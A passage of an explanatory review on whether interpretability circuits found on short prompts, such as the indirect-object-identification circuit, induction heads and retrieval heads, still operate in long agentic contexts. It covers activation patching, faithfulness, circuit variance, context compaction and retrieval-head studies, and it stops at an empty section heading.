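# Do circuits found on short prompts still operate in long agentic contexts?

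## What a circuit is and what changes in an agent's context

A circuit is a small set of components and connections in a language model that together produce a particular behaviour. Finding circuits is part of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer a trained network's computation into steps a person can follow. Researchers usually look for circuits using short prompts of a few dozen tokens, generated from a template so that they can change one word and see what changes inside the model.

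An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop. The model issues a command, the program executes it and appends the result to the text, and the model reads the whole text again before its next move. By the time an agent takes an important action, its context may contain tens of thousands of tokens of instructions, file contents, error messages and its own earlier output. Anyone who hopes to explain or monitor an agent with a circuit found on short prompts needs to know whether the circuit still operates in contexts this long.

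### Tokens, the residual stream and attention

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running vector at each token position the residual stream. Each layer reads from the stream and adds its result back, so the stream is the sum of the original token vector and everything that earlier layers have added. Whatever a layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it.

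Each layer contains two kinds of component. A feed-forward network, or MLP, works on one position at a time. Attention heads move information between positions, and they do most of the work in the circuits discussed here. At every position a head computes a query, a key and a value, each a short vector that it derives from the residual stream. To decide how much position i should read from an earlier position j, the head compares the query at i with the key at j. In the form that Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, give, the attention weight is

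Aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ · kₘ / √d)

where the sum runs over every position m up to and including i, and d is the length of the query and key vectors. The head then takes the average of the values, weighted by A, and adds a linear transformation of it to the residual stream at i.

Softmax exponentiates a head's attention scores and divides each result by their sum, so the weights are all positive and add up to one. If a head scores "Mary" at 4 and "John" at 2 and there are no other tokens, "Mary" gets a weight of 0.88 and "John" 0.12. Adding any other token, however irrelevant, lowers both weights, which is one reason to suspect that context length itself matters.

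Elhage and colleagues point out that where an attention head reads from (set by its queries and keys) is separable from what it copies (set by its values and output transformation). So a head can fail in a long context because it attends to the wrong tokens, even if it can still copy correctly.

### How researchers find a circuit

The standard example comes from Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022). *Interpretability in the Wild* studied how GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 12 layers of 12 heads each, performs indirect object identification (IOI). For example, the model should continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Wang and colleagues generated such sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. They measured the logit difference, which is the raw score the model gives the right name minus the score it gives the wrong one. Over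 100,000 sentences, the difference averaged 3.56, and the model preferred the right name 99.3% of the time.

For contrast, they also filled the same templates with three unrelated names, so that no name repeats and no answer stands out. The grammar stays the same, so any difference inside the model between the two prompts comes from the names and from one of them appearing twice in the original.

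Activation patching uses that difference. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the method. The researcher runs the model on one prompt and saves its internal activations, then runs it on the other prompt, overwriting one activation with the saved version, and measures how much the output changes. Repeating this for every component shows which ones matter. Putting a contrast-prompt activation into the normal run tests whether a component is necessary ("noising"), while putting a normal activation into the contrast run tests whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour ("denoising"). The two tests can give different results. For example, if either of two heads can do the job alone, corrupting one of them changes nothing, so noising misses both.

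A simpler intervention is masking, or ablation, which switches a component off. The researcher sets the component's output to zero or, better, to its average over many prompts, since later components may rely on that average.

Wang and colleagues used a variant, path patching, that changes what a head sends along one route and leaves its other routes alone. They started at the output and worked backwards, asking at each stage which heads fed the ones they had just found. The circuit they arrived at has 26 heads in seven classes. In the example sentence it works roughly like this:

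- Duplicate Token Heads, active at the second "John", attend to the first one and register that the name has occurred before. Previous Token Heads and Induction Heads reach the same result together by another route.
- S-Inhibition Heads ("S" for subject) carry that information to the end of the sentence and write it into the queries of the next group.
- Name Mover Heads, at the last position, attend to the names and copy what they attend to. The inhibition steers them away from "John", so they put an average attention weight of 0.59 on "Mary".
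- Negative Name Mover Heads push against the right answer, perhaps as a hedge against confident mistakes.
- Backup Name Mover Heads copy the name to the output only when the regular Name Movers are out of action.

The S-Inhibition Heads send two signals, one for the identity of the repeated name and one for the position where it first occurred. Wang and colleagues found that the position signal had the larger effect, which matters for long contexts because it means the circuit depends on position information.

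A circuit is faithful to the extent that, run alone, it reproduces what the full model does. To test this, Wang and colleagues replaced every attention head outside the circuit with its average over the contrast prompts, left the MLPs running, and measured the logit difference again. It differed from the full model's by 0.46, or 13%, so the circuit is usually described as 87% faithful. That score is less decisive than it looks, because a smaller version without the backup and negative heads scored about as well. Wang and colleagues also searched for sets of heads whose removal would make the circuit and the model behave differently. Some sets produced a gap of 3.09, nearly as large as the original logit difference, so the model evidently has ways of doing the task that the circuit leaves out.

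These results all depend on the prompts used. Wang and colleagues even computed their averages separately for each template, because the word at a given position plays a different grammatical role in each. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that patching results do not support claims about behaviour outside the distribution of prompts that produced them. Experiments on GPT-2 small cannot show whether circuits still operate in long agentic contexts, because the model accepts at most 1,024 tokens. The question for agents concerns larger models, where researchers find circuits in much the same way.

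Some newer circuits consist of features instead of heads. A feature is a direction in activation space that represents a concept. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) trains a substitute for the model's MLPs that expresses their output through a large dictionary of features, then graphs how the features influence one another on a single prompt. The method holds the attention weights fixed at their values on that prompt, so the graph shows what information moved between tokens but not why the heads attended where they did. This omission is serious for long contexts, because much of what might change there is where heads attend.

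### What an agent's context holds

An agent's trajectory is the full record of its run. *The Complexity Trap* (Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a system prompt, a user's task, and then a series of turns, each made of reasoning, an action and an observation (the tool's output). Unless the record is altered, the model reads all of it at every turn.

Joshi, Dixit and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Time Context Sparsity*, describe their software tasks as taking about 67 turns, with a context that grows past 100,000 tokens, but the two numbers do not describe the same run. When the 27-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-27B fixes issues in the Django web framework, the context starts at about 1,000 tokens and reaches about 20,000 by turn 60 on a typical successful run, growing by about 300 tokens a turn. Only the longest runs, which hit the 250-turn limit, exceed 100,000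 tokens.

Other setups fill the context window faster. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) ran four models on 500 real GitHub issues. With no trimming, 78.7% of runs outgrew a window of 32,000 tokens and 8.7% outgrew one of 128,000. At the larger window, the median run took about 40 turns for a 30-billion-parameter model and just over 70 for a 550-billion-parameter model. Sessions with a user can run much longer. In *SWE-INTERACT* (2026), the average session had about seven user messages, but one of the longest had 27 and took the agent over 1,000 steps. The context can also be long from the start. Joshi and colleagues cite a report of an agent system, openclaw, with system prompts of up to 160,000 tokens.

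Most of the text in an agent's context is usually tool output. Lindenbauer and colleagues estimate from preliminary runs on 50 tasks that it makes up about 84% of the tokens in an average turn of SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent. A single file listing or test log can add thousands of tokens. The proportion depends on the agent. *SHERLOC* (2026), which uses a model that reasons at length to locate faulty code, reports averages of 19,500 tokens of reasoning, 9,000 of tool output and 4,500 of input messages. A circuit might therefore have to operate on text that is mostly compiler errors in one agent and mostly the model's own prose in another.

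The context also may not contain the full record of what happened, because agent software cuts long contexts to save money and stay within the model's limit. Lindenbauer and colleagues compare two common methods, blanking old tool output and having a model summarise old turns. Fan and colleagues test a staged combination of the two, and Anthropic's *Context editing* documentation gives the defaults for developers using Claude models.

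| Method | When it acts | What it replaces | What stays word for word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blanking, in Lindenbauer and colleagues | Once a tool output is more than 10 turns old | That output, with a placeholder | All reasoning and actions; recent outputs |
| Summarising, in Lindenbauer and colleagues | After 31 turns have accumulated | The oldest 21 turns, with a summary | System prompt, task, last 10 turns |
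| Staged, in Fan and colleagues | At 60% of the window, then at 85% | Bulky tool outputs in the middle, then the oldest middle turns | System prompt, task, at least the last two turns |
| Tool result clearing, Anthropic | Past 100,000 input tokens | The oldest tool results, with placeholders | The last three tool uses and their results |
| Compaction in the developer kit, Anthropic | Past 100,000 tokens | The whole history, with a summary | Nothing |

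In Anthropic's worked example, compaction shrinks a history of nearly 100,000 tokens to between 2,000 and 3,000. OpenAI's compaction service returns an encrypted item that OpenAI says is not meant for people to interpret, so an outside researcher cannot read part of the model's input.

An agent's context repeatedly grows and then shrinks sharply, so the tokens of a fact the agent read at turn 5 may no longer be there at turn 50. If a circuit fails to retrieve the fact because those tokens are gone, that doesn't mean the circuit has broken.

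### Three senses in which a circuit may still operate

A circuit could "still operate" in a long context in three senses. The same components could be active, meaning that the heads that mattered on the short prompt attend to the right tokens and affect the output on the long one. The components could carry out the same algorithm, such as finding the repeated name, suppressing it and copying the other. Or the circuit could still account for most of the behaviour, so that the model would answer much the same with everything else switched off. Researchers test these in different ways, and even on short prompts a circuit can pass one test and fail another.

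A circuit can contain most of the right components and still fail to reproduce the behaviour. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) compares Wang and colleagues' hand-built IOI circuit with circuits found by a fast automatic method. The smallest automatic circuit that contained at least 90% of the hand-built circuit's nodes had a faithfulness of 0%. On a number-comparison task, the corresponding circuit reached 51%. So even if a study found that 90% of a circuit's heads were still active at 50,000 tokens, those heads might no longer produce the answer.

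An active head does not always do the job it was named for. Researchers first described induction heads as completing patterns. If "A B" appeared earlier and A comes up again, the heads promote B as the next token. Wang and colleagues confirmed that two heads in the IOI circuit do this on repeated random tokens. In the IOI sentence, though, the Induction Heads' output serves as a pointer to the position of the first "John", which the S-Inhibition Heads then use. The heads show the same familiar attention pattern in both cases, so attention alone does not reveal the difference. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* studies transformers trained on artificial sequences, in which several independent quantities occupy separate subspaces of the residual stream, but the attention circuits that update those quantities need not be separate. A list of heads therefore may not identify a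 single algorithm.

The component test can also be too pessimistic. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the Name Mover Heads at once, the logit difference fell by only 5% because backup heads took over. Of the eight backup heads they examined, four resembled Name Movers and the others behaved in various ways. If something similar happened deep in an agent's run, a researcher who checked the original heads would report a failure that didn't show up in the model's output.

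Matching the output does not establish that the algorithm is the same. Ameisen and colleagues correct their substitute model so that it reproduces the original's activations and output exactly on the prompt under study, but they warn that it may still use a different mechanism. To check, they perturb a feature and see whether the two models respond alike, a property they call mechanistic faithfulness. Showing that the same algorithm operates in a long context requires a similar experiment. For IOI, researchers could alter only the position signal and see whether the Name Movers shift their attention as they do on the short prompt.

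### Four things that change together

Suppose a circuit accounts for most of a behaviour on a 15-token sentence but much less of it at turn 60 of an agent's run. Any of four changes could explain the drop. The context is longer. It contains code and logs instead of tidy sentences. The relevant text is farther back, so a user's instruction that came just before the model's first action is now 20,000 tokens away. The model's role has also changed from continuing a sentence to acting as an assistant with a task and tools, and it now reads text marked as coming from a user, a tool or itself.

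A longer prompt can cause errors because of its content rather than its length. In a small demonstration on the IOI task, Wang and colleagues inserted an extra sentence between the two clauses. When it repeated the right name ("Mary had a good day"), the model preferred the wrong answer 23.4% of the time, against 0.7% on the original prompts. When it repeated the wrong name, "John", the error rate was 0.4%, although the added length was the same. The errors came from repeating the right name, which misled a circuit that works by detecting duplicates. An agent's context is full of repeated names, file paths and function calls, so longer contexts are likely to bring this kind of interference in practice.

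A turn's role also tends to change as the context grows. Fan and colleagues had a language model label each turn of their coding runs by activity, and the runs tend to move from locating the fault to reproducing it, fixing it, and verifying the fix. Comparing early and late turns therefore partly compares searching for a fault with checking a fix.

A fair test changes one of these factors and holds the others fixed. Heimersheim and Nanda show how to do this on a small scale with variations on the IOI sentence. One variation replaces a name and keeps the grammar, and another swaps the order of the two names without changing who gives and who receives. Each reveals a different property that the model tracks. Researchers can use the same approach with thousands of tokens. To vary length, they put neutral filler before the test sentence, which leaves the distances inside it unchanged. To vary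 position, they keep the total length fixed and move the relevant clause further back. To vary content, they replace prose filler with the same number of tokens of test logs. To vary role, they present identical words once as a user's message and once as a tool's result.

These changes can't be separated perfectly. Adding filler at the front also shifts the absolute position of every word after it, and some effects may appear only when changes are combined. For example, losing track of a distant instruction may be harmless until the text in between contains a conflicting one. Experiments therefore have to test single changes first and then combinations.

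Real agent trajectories don't isolate the effect of context length, even when compaction replaces a long context with a short summary and the task stays the same. In Anthropic's example, the summary also reduces file contents to a few lines of notes, moves the user's request, and rewrites that request as part of an assistant message.

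## How much circuits vary between short prompts

To tell whether length caused a circuit to fail at 50,000 tokens, a researcher first needs to know how much circuits differ between two 15-token sentences. They can differ a good deal, and in one model swapping the order of two names is enough to cause such a difference. Researchers disagree about whether a different set of components means that the model computes its answer differently.

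### Prompts on which the stated algorithm should fail

The IOI circuit is supposed to find the names, discard any repeated name, and output the one left. If both names are repeated, none is left. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, Vaidyanathan et al., 2024) builds such prompts for GPT-2 small by inserting "Mary was happy" between the two clauses. In another set, "Mary" appears three times and "John" twice.

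GPT-2 small did worse on these prompts but still preferred "Mary". With both names repeated, its average logit difference was 2.118, which corresponds to a probability of about 89% for "Mary" if "John" is the only alternative. Surprisingly, when Nainani and colleagues ran the original circuit alone, it did better than the full model.

| Prompt | Logit difference, full model | Original circuit alone | Faithfulness of original circuit | Circuit found on these prompts |
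|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong name repeated | 3.484 | 3.119 | 0.895 | 3.119 |
| Both names repeated | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.285 | 1.621 |
| Right name three times, wrong name twice | 1.227 | 3.174 | 2.586 | 0.974 |

Faithfulness here is the circuit's logit difference divided by the model's, so a score of 2.586 is a failure even though the circuit gets the answer right. The ablation used in the test caused the high score. In the original prompts only "John" was repeated, so the circuit includes a path from the second "John" to the heads that detect duplicates, but none from a second "Mary". Ablating everything outside the circuit therefore removed those heads' input from the second "Mary", and the S-Inhibition Heads had only "John" to suppress.

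The intact model lacks this advantage. One of its S-Inhibition Heads, 8.6 (layer 8, head 6), divides its attention about evenly between the two repeated names. Two others, 7.3 and 7.9, still attend mostly to the second "John", and Nainani and colleagues suggest that this is why the model usually succeeds. An earlier head, 2.2, favours whichever name came first, and the model does better when that name is the right answer.

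When Nainani and colleagues searched for a circuit from scratch on the new prompts, they found the same 26 heads doing the same jobs. The only additions were 10 connections for the second "Mary" and 10 more for the third. They took this as evidence that circuits generalise well. But they studied one small model on one task, and they averaged over many prompts, which later researchers stopped doing.

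The accidental finding may matter more for long contexts, because an agent's context can contain hundreds of repeated names and file paths. Ablating everything outside a short-prompt circuit would cut the circuit off from most of these repeats, so the circuit could score well at a length where the full model fails.

### A circuit for every prompt

*Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Tassis et al., 2026) traces a separate circuit for each IOI prompt that a model answered correctly. The study used 3,000 prompts, made from 15 wordings and two name orders, and tested GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2 2B. Its method, ACC++, works backwards from the output. For each attention head that matters, it measures how much every earlier component contributes to the head's query and key along particular directions. It then removes the largest contributions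 one by one until the head's attention to the token it attends to falls below a threshold. The removed contributions are the signals that made the head attend to that token, and the method next traces the components that wrote them.

In all three models, the circuit for the task varied with the prompt. The circuits fell into families, but the prompt feature that separated the families depended on the model. In GPT-2 small, the circuits grouped by the order of the names, so "Mary and John … John" and "John and Mary … John" produced different circuits. Pythia-160M is about the same size, but its circuits grouped by wording, and name order had little effect. In Gemma-2 2B, the circuits grouped only weakly by either feature.

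The signals show differences that a list of heads would miss. Name Mover head 9.9 appears in both of GPT-2 small's families and copies the right name in both, but the signals it receives in the two families have a negative cosine similarity, so they point in roughly opposing directions. When the right name comes second, four earlier heads mark it as the second item in a pair, and head 8.6 writes a matching mark at the end of the sentence, which makes head 9.9 attend to the name. When the right name comes first, the match relies on more general features of repeated structure. Different heads can also receive nearly the same signal, as head 3.2 does in one family and head 4.7 in the other. A language model wrote these descriptions of the signals, and only 63% of GPT-2 small's signals had a description that beat a comparison with random text, so the evidence for the families is stronger than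 the evidence for how each one works.

*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) found even sharper differences on subject-verb agreement, where the model must choose a singular or plural verb to match the subject. In GPT-2 small, the sentence templates split into two groups, and the circuits for one group shared almost no connections with the circuits for the other. In one case, Wu and colleagues patched a circuit found on one sentence to encourage plural verbs on another, but the model moved towards singular verbs. They argue that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable because nobody can test every template.

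That conclusion may be too strong. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) studied subject-verb agreement in Pythia-1b and found that 18 neurons and one attention head carry most of the signal. The same circuit worked on sentences from Wikipedia and on several sentence types, including some with a relative clause between subject and verb. The two studies used different models and search methods, and either difference could explain why their results differ.

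### Different components, one mechanism

A search can return two different circuits even when the model does the same thing both times. If either of two connections is enough for the task, a search that deletes unimportant connections one at a time will discard one and then have to keep the other. A slight change in the prompts can change which one it keeps.

Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, tested whether this explains the differences between circuits. The models had to copy a word from an earlier occurrence of a repeated sequence. The researchers varied how common the words were in the training data, using four frequency bands and a mixed control. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters.

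Overlap is the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in either. Circuits for different frequency bands had an average overlap of 0.37 to 0.76, depending on the model. Repeating the search with fresh words from the same band gave an overlap only 0.013 to 0.032 higher, so most of the difference between circuits came from the search rather than from specialisation by frequency.

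Makou and colleagues then tested what the differing connections do. Connections selected for only one band improved accuracy on the other bands 81% to 97% as much as on their own band. In models above 70 million parameters, the connections shared by at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. They also swapped the residual stream at the final position between prompts from different bands. In the four larger models, the output followed the prompt that the swapped-in residual stream came from at least 94% of the time, about as often as when both prompts came from the same band.

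To check whether these tests could detect a real difference, Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to either copy from the prompt or answer from a memorised table, depending on a cue word. The circuits for the two rules had an overlap of only 0.21, and connections specific to one rule did not help with the other.

A small test of prompt length removed ten filler words from the copying prompt, which shortened it from 21 tokens to 11 without changing the rule. In Pythia-160M, the circuits for the two lengths had an overlap of 0.539, but each kept on average 96.7% of its accuracy when tested at the other length. The circuit therefore probably didn't change considerably when the prompt nearly doubled in length, although a comparison of component lists alone would suggest that it did.

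This doesn't refute Franco and colleagues. They changed the name order and wording, whereas changing how common the words are keeps the prompt's structure the same. Franco and colleagues did not test whether a circuit from one family works on another, and Makou and colleagues did not look for different signals inside the same component.

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, varied the syntax, complexity or subject matter of four tasks, found a circuit for each variant, and tested it on the others. Across GPT-2 small, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, 43 of 136 pairs of circuits transferred in both directions, 86 in one direction only and 7 in neither. The overlap between two circuits poorly predicted whether they transferred both ways or only one, with median overlaps of 0.54 and 0.55 respectively.

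One of their failures involved position. Given a list of objects and the boxes that hold them, Qwen2.5-7B has to name the object in a particular box. Even within a few dozen tokens, the circuit for the first object failed to carry over to later ones. Its faithfulness was 0.93 on its own prompts but only 0.27 when the question was about the eighth object. A later section covers how lookup changes further as lists grow.

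Pooling prompts does not solve the problem, because the search can merge separate circuits into one. When Rai and colleagues mixed addition problems with the box task, the search on Llama-3.1-8B returned a single circuit with a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. The circuit found on addition alone had a faithfulness of −0.17 on boxes, and most of the pooled circuit's connections belonged to only one of the two tasks. A researcher who pooled short and long prompts could likewise find a faithful circuit that combines two separate ones, one for each length.

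### Circuit stability as inputs grow

Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, proposed a way to measure how much a circuit changes across versions of a task, including larger ones. Instead of deciding whether each connection is in or out of the circuit, Sun gives every connection e a score,

c(e) = E[L(M without e) − L(M)],

which is the average change in a performance measure L when e is ablated from the model M. Sun calls the full set of scores a soft circuit. To compare two versions of a task, Sun ranks the connections by score in each and computes the correlation between the rankings. A model's circuit is stable if this correlation stays high, on average, across versions.

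Sun applied this to addition in Gemma-2-2b, with each number having one to eight digits. The 64 combinations of lengths form about five families at a correlation threshold of 0.6. Adding two seven-digit numbers and adding two eight-digit numbers fall in the same family. Swapping the order of a two-digit and a seven-digit number puts the problem in a different family, although its total length stays the same. So the relative size of the numbers mattered more than total length. Accuracy fell smoothly within a family and sharply between families, and in some cases swapping the two numbers changed it by more than 20 percentage points.

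If the same pattern held for longer prompts, a gradual decline in accuracy would suggest that one circuit was becoming less reliable, while a sudden drop would suggest a switch to another circuit. This would be only a clue, because the number of families depends on the threshold. At 0.4, all 64 combinations form one family, and as the threshold approaches 1, each combination becomes its own family. Sun also points out that two soft circuits can differ while carrying out the same algorithm.

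### Why token positions matter more in longer prompts

Most automatic searches give each connection a single score for the whole prompt, usually by adding up its effects at every token position. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, identify two errors this can cause. A connection that scores +100 at one position and −100 at another gets a total of zero, so the search discards it despite its large effects. A connection that scores 2 at one position and 0 at another ranks below one that scores 1.5 at both, even though it has the largest effect at any single position.

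Both errors occur in practice. Haklay and colleagues measured how the top 1% of connections changed under different ranking methods, using IOI prompts in GPT-2 small. Avoiding the cancellation changed 17.1% of these connections, compared with 3.9% when only the sample of prompts changed. Ranking connections by their largest effect at any position, instead of their total effect, changed 17.5%.

Longer prompts make the second error worse because the sum covers more positions. A connection with an effect of 0.001 at each of 50,000 positions would total 50 and outrank a connection with an effect of 10 at the one token that holds the answer.

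Haklay and colleagues' alternative, position-aware edge attribution patching (PEAP), scores each connection separately at each position. It also scores connections between positions by estimating how the output would change if an attention head received a different query, key or value from a particular token. On a task where the model must give a later year than the one in the prompt, PEAP found circuits that were about as faithful as the standard method's but had orders of magnitude fewer connections.

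The computation required rises quickly with prompt length. Within each head, every token can attend to itself and every earlier token, so a prompt of T tokens has T(T + 1)/2 pairs of positions, or 120 pairs for 15 tokens and about 1.25 billion for 50,000. Positions also don't naturally line up across prompts of different lengths. Haklay and colleagues handle this with a schema that divides every prompt into the same sequence of labelled spans, so that "war" in one sentence and "Black Plague" in another both count as the subject.

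A schema could divide an agent's context into the user's request, tool results and the latest action. But PEAP adds up the effects within each span, so opposing effects can still cancel out inside a long one, such as a 5,000-token test log. Runs with different numbers of turns also have different sequences of spans.

Ignoring position can also make a circuit look more stable than it is. Makou and colleagues acknowledge that their transfer tests keep a selected connection at every position, so a circuit might pass even if two kinds of prompt use that connection at different positions.

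### What "the same circuit" can mean across lengths

A reasonable standard is that the circuit found on short prompts predicts what the model does on long ones about as well as it does on other short prompts with the same structure. Requiring an identical list of components would be too strict, because repeated searches on the same kind of short prompt don't return identical lists. Finding the same heads isn't enough either, since head 9.9 can perform the same function in response to different signals.

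Testing for an effect of length requires two baselines on short prompts. The first measures how much results vary when the search is repeated on similar prompts, and the second measures how much they vary when the wording or order changes. Only a drop larger than both is evidence that length has an effect. The researcher should test the circuit in both directions, keeping only the selected connections and matching positions by their role in the prompt. Makou and colleagues found that the choice of connections matters, since keeping every outgoing connection from the selected components raised the apparent accuracy of their shared core by 22 to 85 percentage points.

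Swapping activations between short and long prompts tests the mechanism more directly. A researcher can take the signal that marks "John" as repeated in a short prompt and insert it at the matching place in a long one. If the signal has the same effect there, the later part of the circuit still responds to it in the same way.

The researcher should also report the raw gap between circuit and model, because faithfulness is a ratio and becomes erratic when the model's own preference is weak. On one sentence, Wu and colleagues found that a 31-connection circuit missed the full model's behaviour by 27%, while a larger circuit missed it by about 8,000%. If a model's preference weakens as the context grows, faithfulness could swing as widely even if the circuit stays the same.

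## Whether the same attention heads retrieve information at any length

Researchers have studied copying in both short prompts and long contexts more than they have most behaviours. Agents depend on copying, for example when they repeat a file path from a tool's output 20,000 tokens earlier. There is good evidence that the same attention heads do the copying in both, but most of it comes from comparing a model before and after training on longer texts. There is much less evidence on whether one model uses the same heads at 1,000 tokens as at 50,000.

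### How induction heads copy

Induction heads, which already appeared in the IOI circuit, complete repeated patterns. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) breaks this into two steps, matching the current text to an earlier place and copying the token found there. Researchers identified these heads in small models, where short repeated sequences are enough to reveal them. Suppose "Kestrel Street" appeared earlier and the model has just read "Kestrel" again. Two heads in different layers work together to predict "Street":

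1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head attends one token back from every position and copies what it finds into the residual stream. The stream at "Street" now records that "Kestrel" came just before.
2. In a later layer, the induction head at the second "Kestrel" produces a query that matches any position whose preceding token was "Kestrel". The key at "Street" contains that information, so the head attends there.
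3. The induction head copies "Street" into the residual stream in a form that raises its score as the next token.

This is called K-composition because an earlier head supplies part of the key. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) also describes Q-composition, in which the earlier head supplies part of the query. A duplicate-token head at the second "Kestrel" attends to the first one and copies its position. The induction head then attends to the token after the first "Kestrel".

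Length should affect the two versions differently. In K-composition, the previous-token head attends back only one token and the later match depends on content, so the algorithm doesn't use the distance between the two "Kestrels". Q-composition has to use a position from far back in the text, so it works only if position signals remain usable at that distance. Either version could predict the wrong continuation if "Kestrel" occurs forty times with different words after it.

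### Retrieval heads and their score

In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for attention heads that copy from anywhere in a long text. They used a needle-in-a-haystack test, in which they hid one sentence in a long, unrelated document and asked the model about it. One hidden sentence said that the ideal way to spend a sunny day in San Francisco was to eat a sandwich in Dolores Park.

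A head copies a token, by their definition, if two things are true when the model generates it. The token must belong to the needle, and the position with the head's highest attention weight must be that same token inside the needle. The retrieval score of head h is

score(h) = |g ∩ k| / |k|

where k is the set of tokens in the needle and g is the set that the head copied. A head that copies nine tokens of a ten-token needle scores 0.9. Wu and colleagues ran about 600 tests on each model, with 20 context lengths between 1,000 and 50,000 tokens and the needle at ten different depths. They call a head a retrieval head if its average score is above 0.1.

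Wu and colleagues found retrieval heads in every model they tested. The models came from four families, and the dense ones had 6 billion to 34 billion parameters. The researchers report that less than 5% of heads are retrieval heads, although their detailed results range from about 3% to 6%. Between 45% and 73% of heads never copied a needle token.

In a version of Llama-2-7B with its context extended to 80,000 tokens, masking the top 20 retrieval heads reduced needle accuracy to 63.6%, compared with 94.7% after masking 20 random heads. Masking retrieval heads also impairs step-by-step reasoning. On school maths problems, masking 100 of them cut Mistral-7B-Instruct's accuracy from 45.1% to 2.0%, while masking 100 random heads cut it to 21.3%. With the retrieval heads masked, the model missed facts stated in the problem and made up others. An agent that reasons in writing over many turns therefore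 probably depends on these heads even when it isn't quoting anything.

In the extended Llama model, 12 heads copied at least one needle token in every context tested, while others copied only certain phrases. If those contexts were the ones used to compute the scores, the 12 heads were active at every length from 1,000 to 50,000 tokens. But Wu and colleagues average each head's score over all the lengths, so a head that copies well at 2,000 tokens and poorly at 40,000 could have the same score as one that copies moderately well at both. Ranking the heads separately at each length would show whether the same ones retrieve information at every length.

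### The same heads after context extension

Developers often train a model on short texts first and then on longer ones. Wu and colleagues compared the retrieval scores of attention heads before and after further training. The scores in the original Llama-2-7B, trained on 4,096-token texts, had a correlation of 0.84 with those in the version extended to 80,000 tokens. Training a model for chat also left the ranking of heads mostly intact, with a correlation of 0.87 for Qwen1.5-14B. Correlations between unrelated models were close to zero, as expected, since the numbering of heads is arbitrary. Wu and colleagues conclude that retrieval heads form during the original training and that the extended model uses the same ones.

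Later studies support this. *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* (2026) tracked the 30 highest-scoring heads while a model trained on long texts. The heads' scores rose, but mostly the same heads ranked highest. After the first 20 billion tokens, 24 of the original 30 were still in the top 30, and from then on the overlap between successive checkpoints stayed above 93%.

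In *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval*, Tokui, Yamaguchi and Kobayashi (2026) trained models with 600 million parameters from scratch on sequences of 4,096 tokens, then continued training on sequences of 262,144 tokens. They trained three models at each of three head widths.

| Head width | Retrieval heads before extension | After extension | In both |
|---|---|---|---|
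| 128 | 4.00 | 7.00 | 4.00 |
| 256 | 8.33 | 8.33 | 8.00 |
| 512 | 5.00 | 6.33 | 5.00 |

The numbers are averages over three models. Nearly every early retrieval head was still a retrieval head after extension, and some models gained a few more. Tokui and colleagues also repeated the extension with the attention weight matrices frozen. This lowered the average score on RULER, a set of long-context retrieval tasks, by only about two points out of 100. Most of the benefit of the extra training therefore didn't require changing those matrices.

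However, when Tokui and colleagues measured the heads before extension, they multiplied each query at position p by log(4000 + p) / log 4000. This factor makes attention more concentrated and reaches about 1.5 at the end of a 262,144-token context. The result therefore shows that the right heads existed before extension, but not that they could attend strongly enough without the scaling. The next section explains why the same head might need larger scores in a longer context.

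Keeping the same heads also doesn't guarantee good performance. In a larger experiment with 3-billion-parameter models, Tokui and colleagues' best model averaged 58.5 on RULER across lengths from 4,096 to 262,144 tokens, but scored only 20.6 at the longest. *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early* (2026) found that a model's performance at 32,000 tokens kept improving after the number of retrieval heads and their scores had levelled off. Early in long-context training, the number had grown from 10 to 13 or 14 and the scores had risen quickly. Changes that the retrieval score doesn't measure must therefore have contributed to the later improvement.

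In *From Interpretability to Performance*, Ma and Okazaki (2026) trained an intact model to prefer its normal answers to the worse ones it gave with its retrieval heads masked. The prompts averaged only 64 tokens and the answers about 495, but Llama-3.1-8B's average score on HELMET, a set of long-context tasks, rose from 46.40 to 48.68 at 128,000 tokens. The same training with random heads masked instead raised the score only to 47.04, so most of the gain came from targeting retrieval heads. Training also raised the targeted heads' retrieval scores by 0.051 on average, compared with 0.001 for the other heads. These results suggest that the model uses the same heads in long contexts, since strengthening them on short text shouldn't otherwise have helped much.

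The method worked less well on other models. On Qwen3-8B at 128,000 tokens, masking random heads gave a slightly better result than masking retrieval heads, and Olmo-3-7B showed almost no benefit at any length. Ma and Okazaki attribute the Olmo-3 result to retrieval being spread across many heads. About 68% of the heads in Llama-3.1 had a retrieval score of exactly zero, compared with 7% in Olmo-3, where 88% scored above zero but below the usual threshold. About 4% to 5% of heads are above the threshold in both models, so the standard count of retrieval heads does not show this difference. In a model like Olmo-3, a list of 50 heads could stay the same at every length and still omit many of the heads that retrieve information.

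### Which heads retrieve changes from token to token

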